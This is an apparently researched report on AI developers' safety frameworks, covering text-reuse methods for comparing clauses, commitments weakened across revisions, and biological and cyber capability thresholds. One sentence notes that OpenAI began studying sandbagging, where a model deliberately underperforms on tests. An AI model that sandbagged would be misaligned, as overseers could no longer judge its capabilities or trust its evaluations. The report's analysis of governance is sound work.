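Most bills in the US Congress fail, but parts of them often survive in other bills. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, looked for earlier bills that shared provisions with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. They divided nearly 29,000 bill texts into about 120,000 sections and selected pairs that shared several ten-word sequences. They then used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which comes from genetics, to compare the sections in each pair. It finds the most similar stretches of two passages by adding points for matching text and subtracting points for differences.

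Matching text alone was a poor guide to shared policy ideas. Three annotators read 3,400 of the matches, and only about 16 per cent contained a shared policy idea, meaning both bills gave someone similar legal powers or duties. Another 15 per cent contained different ideas in similar language. The largest group was boilerplate found in many bills, such as requirements to write a report.

The researchers therefore trained a program to screen out boilerplate and set a minimum score for the remaining matches. In tests, this combination caught 97 per cent of the shared ideas, though about a third of the matches it accepted were false. With a better boilerplate filter, they found that 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills. About a quarter of those bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law.

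The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because the annotators read only passages that the algorithm had already matched. The test therefore could not include two bills that proposed the same thing in different words.

In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) applied the same algorithm to about 500,000 state bills and checked the results against tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by theme rather than wording. Pairs of bills with high scores nearly always came from the same table, but most pairs from the same table had low scores. Some of those low scores are not a problem, since two bills on one theme may propose different policies. Still, the result suggests that a high score is good evidence of a connection, while a low score is only weak evidence against one.

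Other checks support the first half of that conclusion. States that had often adopted each other's policies shared more text, and so did legislators with similar political views. Linder and colleagues also found that Republicans in different states shared more text than Democrats did. About 0.66 per cent of pairs of Republican bills scored above 100, compared with 0.43 per cent of Democratic pairs.

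### Copied text in treaties

Trade agreements are a closer parallel to safety frameworks because each is a complete document on the same subject as the others, written by people who can read the earlier ones. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 two-party agreements from 1954 to 2009 and counted every run of at least five matching words. The median agreement shared 69 per cent of its text with a single existing one. Canada was negotiating with Peru and Colombia at about the same time, and its agreement with Peru contains annexes that list the "Schedule of Colombia".

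Much of the heaviest copying came from countries reusing text from their own earlier treaties. Among the treaties that copied most, the second-closest match often overlapped by 80 per cent or more, nearly as much as the closest, so the best match doesn't reliably identify the source. Both problems arise with safety frameworks, because OpenAI reuses its own definitions and several companies have drawn on the same advice.

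IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (2016) describes a similar project by Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy, who compared 1,628 investment treaties. They cut each treaty into five-character pieces and measured how many pieces each pair shared. The investment chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, overlapped by 81 per cent with an earlier agreement between the United States and Colombia. Alschner and Skougarevskiy treat similar wording as a good sign of similar obligations because treaty drafters rarely change an established phrase just for style.

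That assumption is doubtful for AI developers, who have no common drafting tradition and don't even use the same name for a capability threshold. It also has limits for treaties. In *Convergence and Divergence in the Investment Treaty Universe*, Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2016) judged text similarity inadequate once they turned from whole treaties to individual clauses, because treaties used different words for the same subject, put different content under the same title, or spread across several articles what another treaty put in one. They therefore combined automated text analysis with a codebook of 66 features. The older treaties shared a core of simple protections, while the newer, more detailed ones increasingly differed in how they handled similar problems. A similarity score for the whole document could easily hide that pattern.

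### How one changed word survives the comparison

Suppose one company writes "we will pause development until safeguards are in place", and another copies the clause but changes "will" to "may". These clauses are short enough to compare by hand.

The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that the clauses share by the number that appear in either. The clauses share eight words, and "will" and "may" bring the total to ten:

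J = 8 / 10 = 0.80

This ignores word order, so a scrambled copy would score just as high. Comparing sequences of words, known as n-grams, partly solves that problem. Each clause contains eight two-word sequences, from "we will" or "we may" to "in place". The changed word breaks two of them and leaves six intact. Ten different sequences appear in total, so the overlap is:

6 / 10 = 0.60

Smith-Waterman alignment goes through both clauses and keeps a running score. Let H(i, j) be the best score for any match that ends at word i of the first clause and word j of the second. The algorithm computes it from the scores of neighbouring positions:

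H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

Here s is 2 if the two words match and −1 if they don't, and g is the cost of skipping a word that appears in only one clause. The zero lets the algorithm abandon a bad stretch and start again. For this pair, it moves straight through both clauses:

| First clause | we | will | pause | development | until | safeguards | are | in | place |
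|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clause | we | may | pause | development | until | safeguards | are | in | place |
| Running score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

Two identical copies would score 18, so the altered copy gets 83 per cent of the maximum. But the obligation to pause is gone, because "may" only gives the company permission, which it didn't need to pause its own work. The altered copy has no binding verb, so it can score at most 1 out of 4 for commitment strength under the scoring rule for single clauses.

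The reverse error is just as easy to produce. A third company might write, "the company must not continue building a model that lacks required protections". If "protections" and "safeguards" mean the same measures, this clause, like the first, requires the company to stop work until the measures exist. But the two clauses share no words, so every score is zero.

The table below compares each clause with the original and adds a version with an exception for competitors. The penalty for skipping a word is 1.

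| Clause compared with the original | Word-set Jaccard | Two-word overlap | Alignment, out of 18 | Same obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we may pause development until safeguards are in place | 0.80 | 0.60 | 15 | No |
| we will pause development unless a competitor continues until safeguards are in place | 0.69 | 0.54 | 14 | No |
| the company must not continue building a model that lacks required protections | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

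No choice of cut-off can fix this, because the only clause that keeps the obligation has the lowest score.

The settings that worked for bills in Congress would not help either. Wilkerson and colleagues kept only matches that contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", and treated the four alike. That makes sense for a statute, where "may" often gives an official a new power, but in a company's policy "may" often means that the company is not making a promise. They also required a match to score at least 1,046, with two points for each matching character. The original clause has 55 characters including spaces, so even an exact copy would score only 110.

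### Teaching a model to recognise similar clauses

Embeddings are the usual remedy for differences in wording. A language model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The analyst compares two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Values near 1 indicate very similar passages. This can reveal that "safeguards" and "protections" are related, which a count of shared words cannot do.

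High embedding similarity is still weak evidence of a shared requirement. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) selected pairs of subsections from US bills with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Annotators then sorted 4,721 pairs into five classes, from "unrelated" to "identical", and judged 51 per cent unrelated, meaning that they shared no policy idea.

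Kim and colleagues used most of these judgements to train language models and the rest to test them. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of real cases that a method finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The best model trained only on the annotated pairs reached 76.9 out of 100, averaged over the five classes, while a classifier based on Smith-Waterman scores reached 37.7. Adding artificial examples, made by cutting, inserting and swapping words, raised the best result to 79.9.

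The model's advantage over alignment was smaller on a task it hadn't been trained for. On the health-reform sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had annotated, it put 52 per cent in the right category, against 43 per cent for alignment. Safety frameworks differ from bills more than one set of bills differs from another, so an analyst should not expect the original accuracy to carry over.

A trained model may also classify a change from "will" to "may" as minor. Kim and colleagues warn that one word can change a policy, as when "tax credit" becomes "tax exemption". But their "almost identical" class includes pairs with single-word changes and nearly equivalent ideas, and a model could well put the altered pause clause there.

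An analyst could instead ask a general-purpose language model to compare the clauses. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) reports how five models rated the similarity of AI policy documents on fifteen topics, from 0 to 5. The ratings varied substantially between models. Three experts also rated two of the document pairs. The experts mostly agreed with one another, but the models' ratings differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but their ratings would still need checking against human judgements of the clauses in question.

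### A procedure for safety frameworks

The following procedure adapts these methods to safety frameworks. It uses the software to decide which clauses people should read side by side.

1. **Split each framework into clauses.** Treat a sentence, bullet point or table cell as a unit, and keep its heading and any condition it depends on. "Halt development" means little without the line that says when. Kim and colleagues excluded subsections of 30 words or fewer because their similarity is hard to measure, but that rule would remove many of the promises that matter here.

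2. **Set aside boilerplate and quoted law.** Remove page headers, contact details and similar material, and label wording from laws and pledges. Lists of boilerplate from research on legislation are unsuitable. Wilkerson and colleagues count reporting requirements as boilerplate, but a promise to publish a report may be exactly what the analyst is studying.

3. **Compute n-gram overlap.** Compare every clause with every clause from the other companies, using two-word sequences for short clauses and five-word sequences to find longer copying. The choice affects the result. Allee and Elsig's average overlap rose by 7 per cent when they accepted three-word matches and fell by 10 per cent when they required a whole sentence.

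4. **Run Smith-Waterman alignment.** Divide each score by the maximum for the shorter clause, so that short promises can compete with long paragraphs. Save the aligned text and a list of the words that differ.

5. **Compare embeddings.** Pick out the clauses that have high embedding similarity but little shared wording. These are the best candidates for the same requirement in different words.

6. **Set a baseline.** Run the same comparisons between the frameworks and unrelated corporate policies, such as those on bribery, privacy or the environment. The scores show how much overlap ordinary corporate English produces.

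7. **Have people check the matches.** Two coders should read each selected pair without seeing its score and decide whether the clauses require the same act under the same conditions. A written coding rule should settle what counts as the same.

In the fourth step, the list of differing words is often more useful than the similarity score. If two clauses match except for a verb, a number, a "not" or an "unless", one company may have adopted another's promise but changed what it requires. The software can list these pairs first for the coders, because sorting by score alone would mix them with copies that keep the original meaning.

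### Choosing the baseline

A score of 0.40 means little until the analyst knows what unrelated documents would score. With twelve frameworks there are 66 pairs of companies. If each framework has 150 clauses, the number of clause comparisons is:

66 × 150 × 150 = 1,485,000

If the analyst chooses a cut-off that only one in 1,000 comparisons with unrelated policies exceeds, ordinary English alone would produce about 1,500 matches between frameworks. A cut-off that one in 100,000 exceeds would reduce this to about 15, which people can easily read. Thirty unrelated policies of the same length would provide 8.1 million comparisons with the frameworks, enough to estimate a rate that low.

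A baseline of corporate policies doesn't control for vocabulary that comes with the subject. Almost any document about severe AI risks will mention "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" weapons, but a bribery policy won't. Two independently written frameworks could therefore look as if one had copied the other if they were compared only with bribery policies. It would help to add a second baseline of writing on AI risk from before September 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework. None of that writing can have been copied from a framework, although developers may have borrowed from it.

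Linder and colleagues deal with common language differently. They keep every match but reduce its score according to how much it resembles a random sample of 1,000 other matches:

adjusted score = original score × (1 − average similarity to the sample)

A match with a score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.3 would fall to 70. With this adjustment, the analyst doesn't have to decide whether each passage is boilerplate. For safety frameworks, however, it would also lower the score of any promise that many companies had copied, which is what the analyst wants to find. Using a sample from unrelated policies would avoid that problem.

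### Limits of comparing twelve frameworks

Linder and colleagues had about 225 million pairs of bills, while a study of twelve companies' frameworks has 66 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each framework appears in eleven of them. Repeating the analysis with each company left out in turn is therefore especially important here.

A dozen documents also contain too few examples to train a model like Kim and colleagues' model, which learned from 3,305 annotated pairs. The framework clauses could form more than a million pairs, but nearly all would be unrelated, and the rest would come from the same few companies. It makes more sense to use existing software and spend the time reading matches. With so little text, the computing takes minutes, so the analyst doesn't need the shortcuts that researchers studying Congress had to use.

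Common sources are harder to deal with, so the comparison with laws and pledges has to come first. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that Anthropic's compliance framework follows California's law almost word for word in promising a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* takes the same approach to legislation, searching more than 500,000 state bills for text from 2,400 model bills, many of them written by lobbyists.

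For frameworks, a simple rule would be to attribute a match to the source if each company's clause is at least as close to the source as it is to the other company's. A shared mistake that the source doesn't contain points to copying instead. The Colombian schedule in the Peruvian agreement is this kind of evidence, since nobody would write it independently.

Even when copying is clear, it may not be clear who copied whom. Wilkerson and colleagues say that text reuse cannot establish causes. Publication dates help, but a company may share a draft before it publishes, and an adviser may give two companies the same sentence. The analyst needs to find when each clause first appeared across all versions of each framework, rather than rely on the date of each company's first framework. If a clause is in one company's first version and another company adds it later, in its third version, the second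 company is more likely to have borrowed it, even if its framework is older.

### A study that could be done now

Nobody seems to have published a text-reuse study comparing AI developers' safety frameworks. A search of research preprints found none, although one may exist on a blog or forum. Related studies have compared other AI policy documents. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, used software to compare 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decision systems and trace how far model legislation had spread. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) compared universities' AI policies using embeddings, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applied both word-based and embedding measures to a large collection of AI policy documents.

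Zhu has already assembled the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, which is the most tedious part of the work. The collection contains nine companion documents and 43 framework files, including some that companies replaced without changing the version label. Three known versions are missing. Zhu analyzes how each company's framework changed between versions, but the collection would work equally well for comparing companies.

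A study could compare the versions in force on 31 March 2025, by which time all twelve companies had published, with those in force on 1 September 2026. For each pair of companies, it would calculate the share of clauses in each framework that match a clause in the other above the baseline cut-off, then average the two shares. It should do this with and without the wording from laws and pledges, to test whether new rules account for any rise in shared wording. Five of the companies have only one labelled version in Zhu's collection, so the ten pairs among those five will probably show little or no change.

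People would then read 400 pairs of clauses:

- the 200 with the highest alignment scores
- 100 with high embedding similarity but little shared wording
- 100 drawn at random from clauses about the same common element, such as halting development

The random group is meant to correct the weakness in the health-reform test, because it can include equivalent promises that the software missed. The analyst should report results for the three groups separately, since the first two deliberately overrepresent likely matches. At three minutes per pair, two coders would need about 40 hours in total. The analyst should publish every pair the coders read, with their decisions and the words that differ.

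Text-reuse detection may find little copying between the voluntary frameworks. Zhang and colleagues cite an Oxford comparison which found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and specificity. A low score would not rule out convergence on the same requirements, as the reworded pause clause illustrates. The compliance documents will probably share more text, because developers wrote them to comply with the same laws.

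## Following commitments through successive revisions

Convergence is a change over time, so an analyst needs comparable scores from at least two dates, but most ratings of frameworks cover only one. Zhu, by contrast, followed 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and found that 75 per cent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment.

### Tracing a clause from one version to the next

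The analyst first pairs each clause in the old version with its successor in the new one. The alignment software that finds copied sentences between companies is useful here too, because a company revising its own document often keeps much of the wording. Some old clauses will have no match. A human reader should look for those throughout the new document and any companion documents before recording a deletion. Zhu gives each commitment one of six outcomes:

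- retained
- strengthened
- weakened
- removed
- relocated, meaning that it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations
- added

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is (as when "will" becomes "may"), what the company discloses, or what a test result leads to. Dropping an item from a list can also be material if the list began with "including", which guaranteed that the rule covered every item, rather than "for example", which only introduced illustrations.

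The coders then rescore both versions under one codebook, preferably without knowing which version is older. The analyst compares the spread and mean of the scores at the two dates.

The scores in this example are invented. Four developers have halt commitments, scored from 0 to 4 with the rule for single clauses. Between the two dates, developer A replaces a trigger that outsiders could check with the phrase "significant risk" and adds an exception that leaves the decision to its chief executive. Each change lowers its score by one point. The other three developers keep their wording unchanged.

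| | First date | Second date, same codebook | Second date, more generous coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Developer B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Developer C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Developer D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.09 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Under one codebook, the spread and the mean both fall. This is downward convergence, and A's revision caused all of it. The last column shows the same documents scored by someone slightly more generous to B and D. The spread is unchanged, but the mean appears to have held steady, so the analyst would miss the weakening.

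### Weakened commitments at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them for SaferAI. In both cases they found commitments that had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Criteria that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, will test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards, outside replication of tests, external audit |
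| xAI | "Would" in several commitments, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May" throughout, including "may notify" | Outside checks on safeguards, external audit, escalation, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring after release draws on four listed sources, such as attempted misuse | "Post-market monitoring", with no list | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
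| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | Acceleration from "historical rates" | Threshold definition, risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

The comparison lists the criteria on which scores fell but not how far they fell. It also covers only weakenings, so it can't show whether either framework became weaker overall. xAI's earlier version was a draft, so withdrawing something from it is less serious than withdrawing a promise, though outsiders had little else to judge the company by at the time.

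xAI also dropped the virology threshold that its draft had proposed. The final text of August 2025 instead limits how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A coder should record a deletion and an addition here, because the draft's threshold measured what a model knows and the later one measures how often it refuses. A model could know far more about viruses than its predecessor and still pass.

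During 2025, METR's count of common elements in xAI's framework rose, while SaferAI's scores for several of xAI's commitments fell. Both findings can be correct, because a revision can add headings while loosening the clauses under them.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

The first Preparedness Framework, a beta version (OpenAI, 2023), tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and divided it into four levels. At Medium, a model's output is about as persuasive as a typical opinion article. At High, it has the effect of a "country-wide change agent", and at Critical it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

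OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025, when recent models had already reached Medium risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Under the new criteria in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. It would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its public rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

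The topic moved to other policies, but the commitment to test models for persuasive ability before release disappeared. The analyst should code the two separately, because coding the whole change as "relocated" would overstate what was kept.

Experts disagreed about the decision. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), one safety researcher outside OpenAI said it seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion under the old framework, so the risk could be measured at least roughly. OpenAI's stronger argument is that the harm is usually gradual and reversible, though this is debatable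 for elections.

The category also partly returned, as harmful manipulation, in OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026.

### Revisions that strengthened or clarified a framework

A fair sample has to include improvements, and the revision that removed persuasion contained several. OpenAI introduced reports on whether its safeguards work, alongside its reports on what models can do. It also began to study "sandbagging", where models deliberately underperform on tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed comparison of the two versions, describes the attention to misaligned models used inside OpenAI as an improvement, since the old version had only one sentence on alignment, but describes the new promise of outside evaluation as weaker. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also wrote on X that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have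 had extra training for a particular task.

Readers can disagree even about whether a change is an improvement. OpenAI's first framework promised a continuing search for unknown kinds of risk, and the revision dropped that promise. Stelling and colleagues cite the old promise as evidence that a gap in today's frameworks has not always existed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the deletion, arguing that the promise never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. A study of written commitments would still code the promise as "removed" and consider whether OpenAI had honoured it under implementation.

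Anthropic's revisions have also strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Its changelog records a new threshold in October 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research, and another in March 2025 for models that help moderately resourced states develop weapons. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Version 3.4 then required fully unredacted risk reports to be available to at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, but also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version.

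Version 3.0 (February 2026) is the hardest to classify. It introduced regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including models that only its staff can use. It also removed the company's promise to halt and references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. That commitment would count as relocated under Zhu's scheme, though for anyone relying on it the effect is close to removal. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably, mainly because of the new reporting.

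A developer's own description of a change isn't enough to classify it. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 mostly clarifications. One did clarify that a doubled rate of AI progress meant progress in capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. But Zhu found five material changes among the version's 61 commitments.

### The case for changing early rules

Developers argue that they wrote the first rules before anyone knew how to test for the dangers. Anthropic (2026) gave biology as its main example when it announced version 3.0. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. The thresholds didn't provide the clear signal that Anthropic had expected to persuade other companies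 and governments to act.

Some of the requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites RAND, which judged its own highest security level "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, argues that a rigid rule can reduce safety. It can divert staff from more useful work, or lead them to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. He suspects that the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect routine security. An unattainable requirement also gives a company a reason to conclude that its model hasn't reached the threshold that triggers it. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad or harmless.

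A small change to Anthropic's testing schedule fits this account well. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, then extended the interval to six because teams were rushing the tests instead of improving them. It also reported that it had just finished a round three days late. The explanation is plausible and the breach was trivial, though a sceptic could say that Anthropic loosened a rule after breaking it.

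### The critics' reply

Critics accept that rules need revision but object to when they are revised and who revises them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Whether it pauses then depends on whether its leaders want to, because if they don't, they will rewrite the rule. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to abandon the if-then structure that some people had based career decisions on.

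Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and asked for specifics about who had promised what. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but it is less reassuring to a regulator or a rival, who can't rely on a rule if the company will replace it once keeping it seems unwise.

The critics' best example of timing is a footnote of 14 May 2025, in which Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard, ASL-3, had to stop. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. It put the standard into effect the same month. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend mainly on theft. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered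 such insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. So the change cleared up a real ambiguity and also removed a possible obligation just before Anthropic would have had to meet it.

Zhu's figures don't settle the dispute. If the early rules were too ambitious, honest corrections would mostly weaken them, so a 75 per cent share of weakenings fits either account. Zhu also counts a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened. The difference in disclosure is harder to reconcile with honest correction. A company that has learned a rule was mistaken has good reason to explain the change, yet developers' published accounts failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Announcements that simply concentrate on new features could produce the same pattern, however. The coding also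 needs an independent human check, since a Claude model did the first pass, Zhu reviewed part of it, and the reliability tests all used models.

### What a change log should record

Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a framework changed, from an enumeration, which lists what changed. California's law requires a justification but not an enumeration. Across all the revisions studied, developers' accounts failed to identify 64 per cent of material changes. The figure is 30 per cent if we exclude cases where an account mentioned the subject of a change but not its direction or substance.

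A redline, which marks every change in the text, helps readers follow commitments from one version to the next. Anthropic (2026) links redlines for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, and has since added one for 3.4, but its version list has none for 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. A redline of that rewrite would be almost unreadable anyway, so a table matching old commitments to new ones would be more useful.

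To help outsiders distinguish adaptation from retreat, a log would need an entry for each changed commitment with:

- the old and new wording, or the place to which the commitment moved
- whether the developer considers it stronger, weaker or mixed
- the evidence that the old rule was mistaken, and when the developer obtained it
- how close current and planned models were to the trigger, and what the old rule would have required for them
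- what now protects against the same risk
- who proposed and approved the change, and any formal objections

The fourth item matters most. Relaxing a rule brings the company little immediate benefit if no model is near a trigger, but outsiders should examine the evidence for the change much more closely if the rule would have delayed next month's release. People often discover a rule's flaws when they first try to apply it, so bad timing doesn't prove that the company is backing away from its commitment. A failed trial of the rule from six months earlier is more convincing than an argument that first appears in the week of the release.

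For persuasion, the log would have recorded that OpenAI's models were one level below the one at which the old rule barred release. For the insider exclusion, it would have recorded that a security standard was about to take effect, and what Anthropic would have had to build to meet the broader reading.

Anthropic already keeps a similar record for its non-binding safety goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves the original wording, target date and outcome of each former goal. The entry on finding ways around the company's own safeguards lists a target of 1 January 2027 and completion on 6 October 2026. A log of binding commitments would be more sensitive, because it would reveal test results for unreleased models. The developer could give those results to an outside reviewer and publish the rest of the log.

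## Comparing how precisely frameworks define dangerous capabilities

Most safeguards and halt commitments apply only after a model crosses a capability threshold, so two developers with identical promises may act at very different times if their thresholds differ. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. That count doesn't show whether the nine companies would react to the same model. To find out, an analyst has to break each threshold into its parts and compare them across frameworks.

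### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has seven parts. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry supplies most of them.

| Part | Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | What kind of danger? | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Actor | Whom does the model help? | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Task | What could that person then do? | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
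| Baseline | Help beyond what? | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Severity | How much harm? | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Test | Which result shows that a model has crossed? | None named; OpenAI develops or adopts tests separately |
| Response | What must the developer do? | Meet its High standards for security and, before release, for safeguards against misuse |

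Frameworks usually use "uplift" to mean the help a model adds relative to a baseline, which is what someone could already do. OpenAI requires this help to be "meaningful" but does not say how much is enough. An analyst can code each part of a threshold as specific, vague or missing, and should be wary of calling two thresholds equivalent if either has a vague part.

### Which dangers recur

METR describes biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common dangers in the frameworks, though the third is less common than the other two. According to METR's list of what each company covers, biological weapons appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks and cyberattacks in ten, or eleven if we count Cohere's concern with malware. Automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of better models, appears in only six: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,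 Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA also cover manipulation.

### Biological thresholds

The next table compares six companies' wording on biological weapons. Several of these thresholds also cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Company and tier | Who gets help | What they could then do | Stated severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
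| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new agent without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a known or new one | As for High |
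| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out "reference scenarios" | "Severe scale" |
| Meta, first outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Complete the laboratory work for known medium-impact weapons | A "catastrophic outcome" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled actors, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat, or develop a highly dangerous new one | None beyond "highly dangerous" |
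| Amazon, description of the risk | Malicious actors | Develop a weapon | "Severe public safety risks" |

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4, the newest on its policy page on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. The wording for the other three companies is as METR quoted it in December 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions, so the table can show how companies write thresholds but not how similar their current frameworks are.

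*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to see whether the three could share a common minimum. It found the closest agreement in the lower biological tier, where all three companies worry about people with limited expertise or resources, but warned that this agreement is only in the wording.

The frameworks use different baselines to judge how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 model could already give would count under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires "significant" help but specifies no baseline. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model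 would "uniquely" enable an attack, which could mean that no other tool can do so or that no other AI model can. On the second reading, a model might not meet Meta's threshold if a rival had released one that enables the same attack.

Until May 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons by "significantly" helping threat actors obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged that this wording, taken literally, described "many models already". Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind. Version 3.3 raised the required capability, since a model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, but lowered the required harm to that of COVID-19. The new text is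 much more precise about the actor, baseline and severity, and it no longer allows the reading under which Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

Companies have also applied the lower tier without being sure that a model met it. Anthropic did this as a precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's own threshold. Because the companies tested different models in different ways, an outsider can't tell whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind's threshold was higher. Running all three companies' assessments on one model would help distinguish these explanations.

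### Cyber thresholds

For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the table gives the general rule that each company applies to all its risk domains, including cyberattacks.

| Company and tier | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the voluntary policy |
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to cyber operations, including by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
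| OpenAI, Critical | Building working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, general rule | Uniquely enabling a scenario that could lead to catastrophe |
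| Microsoft, general rule | Qualitative descriptions of low, medium, high and critical risk |
| Amazon, general rule | An ability that could cause severe public safety risks |

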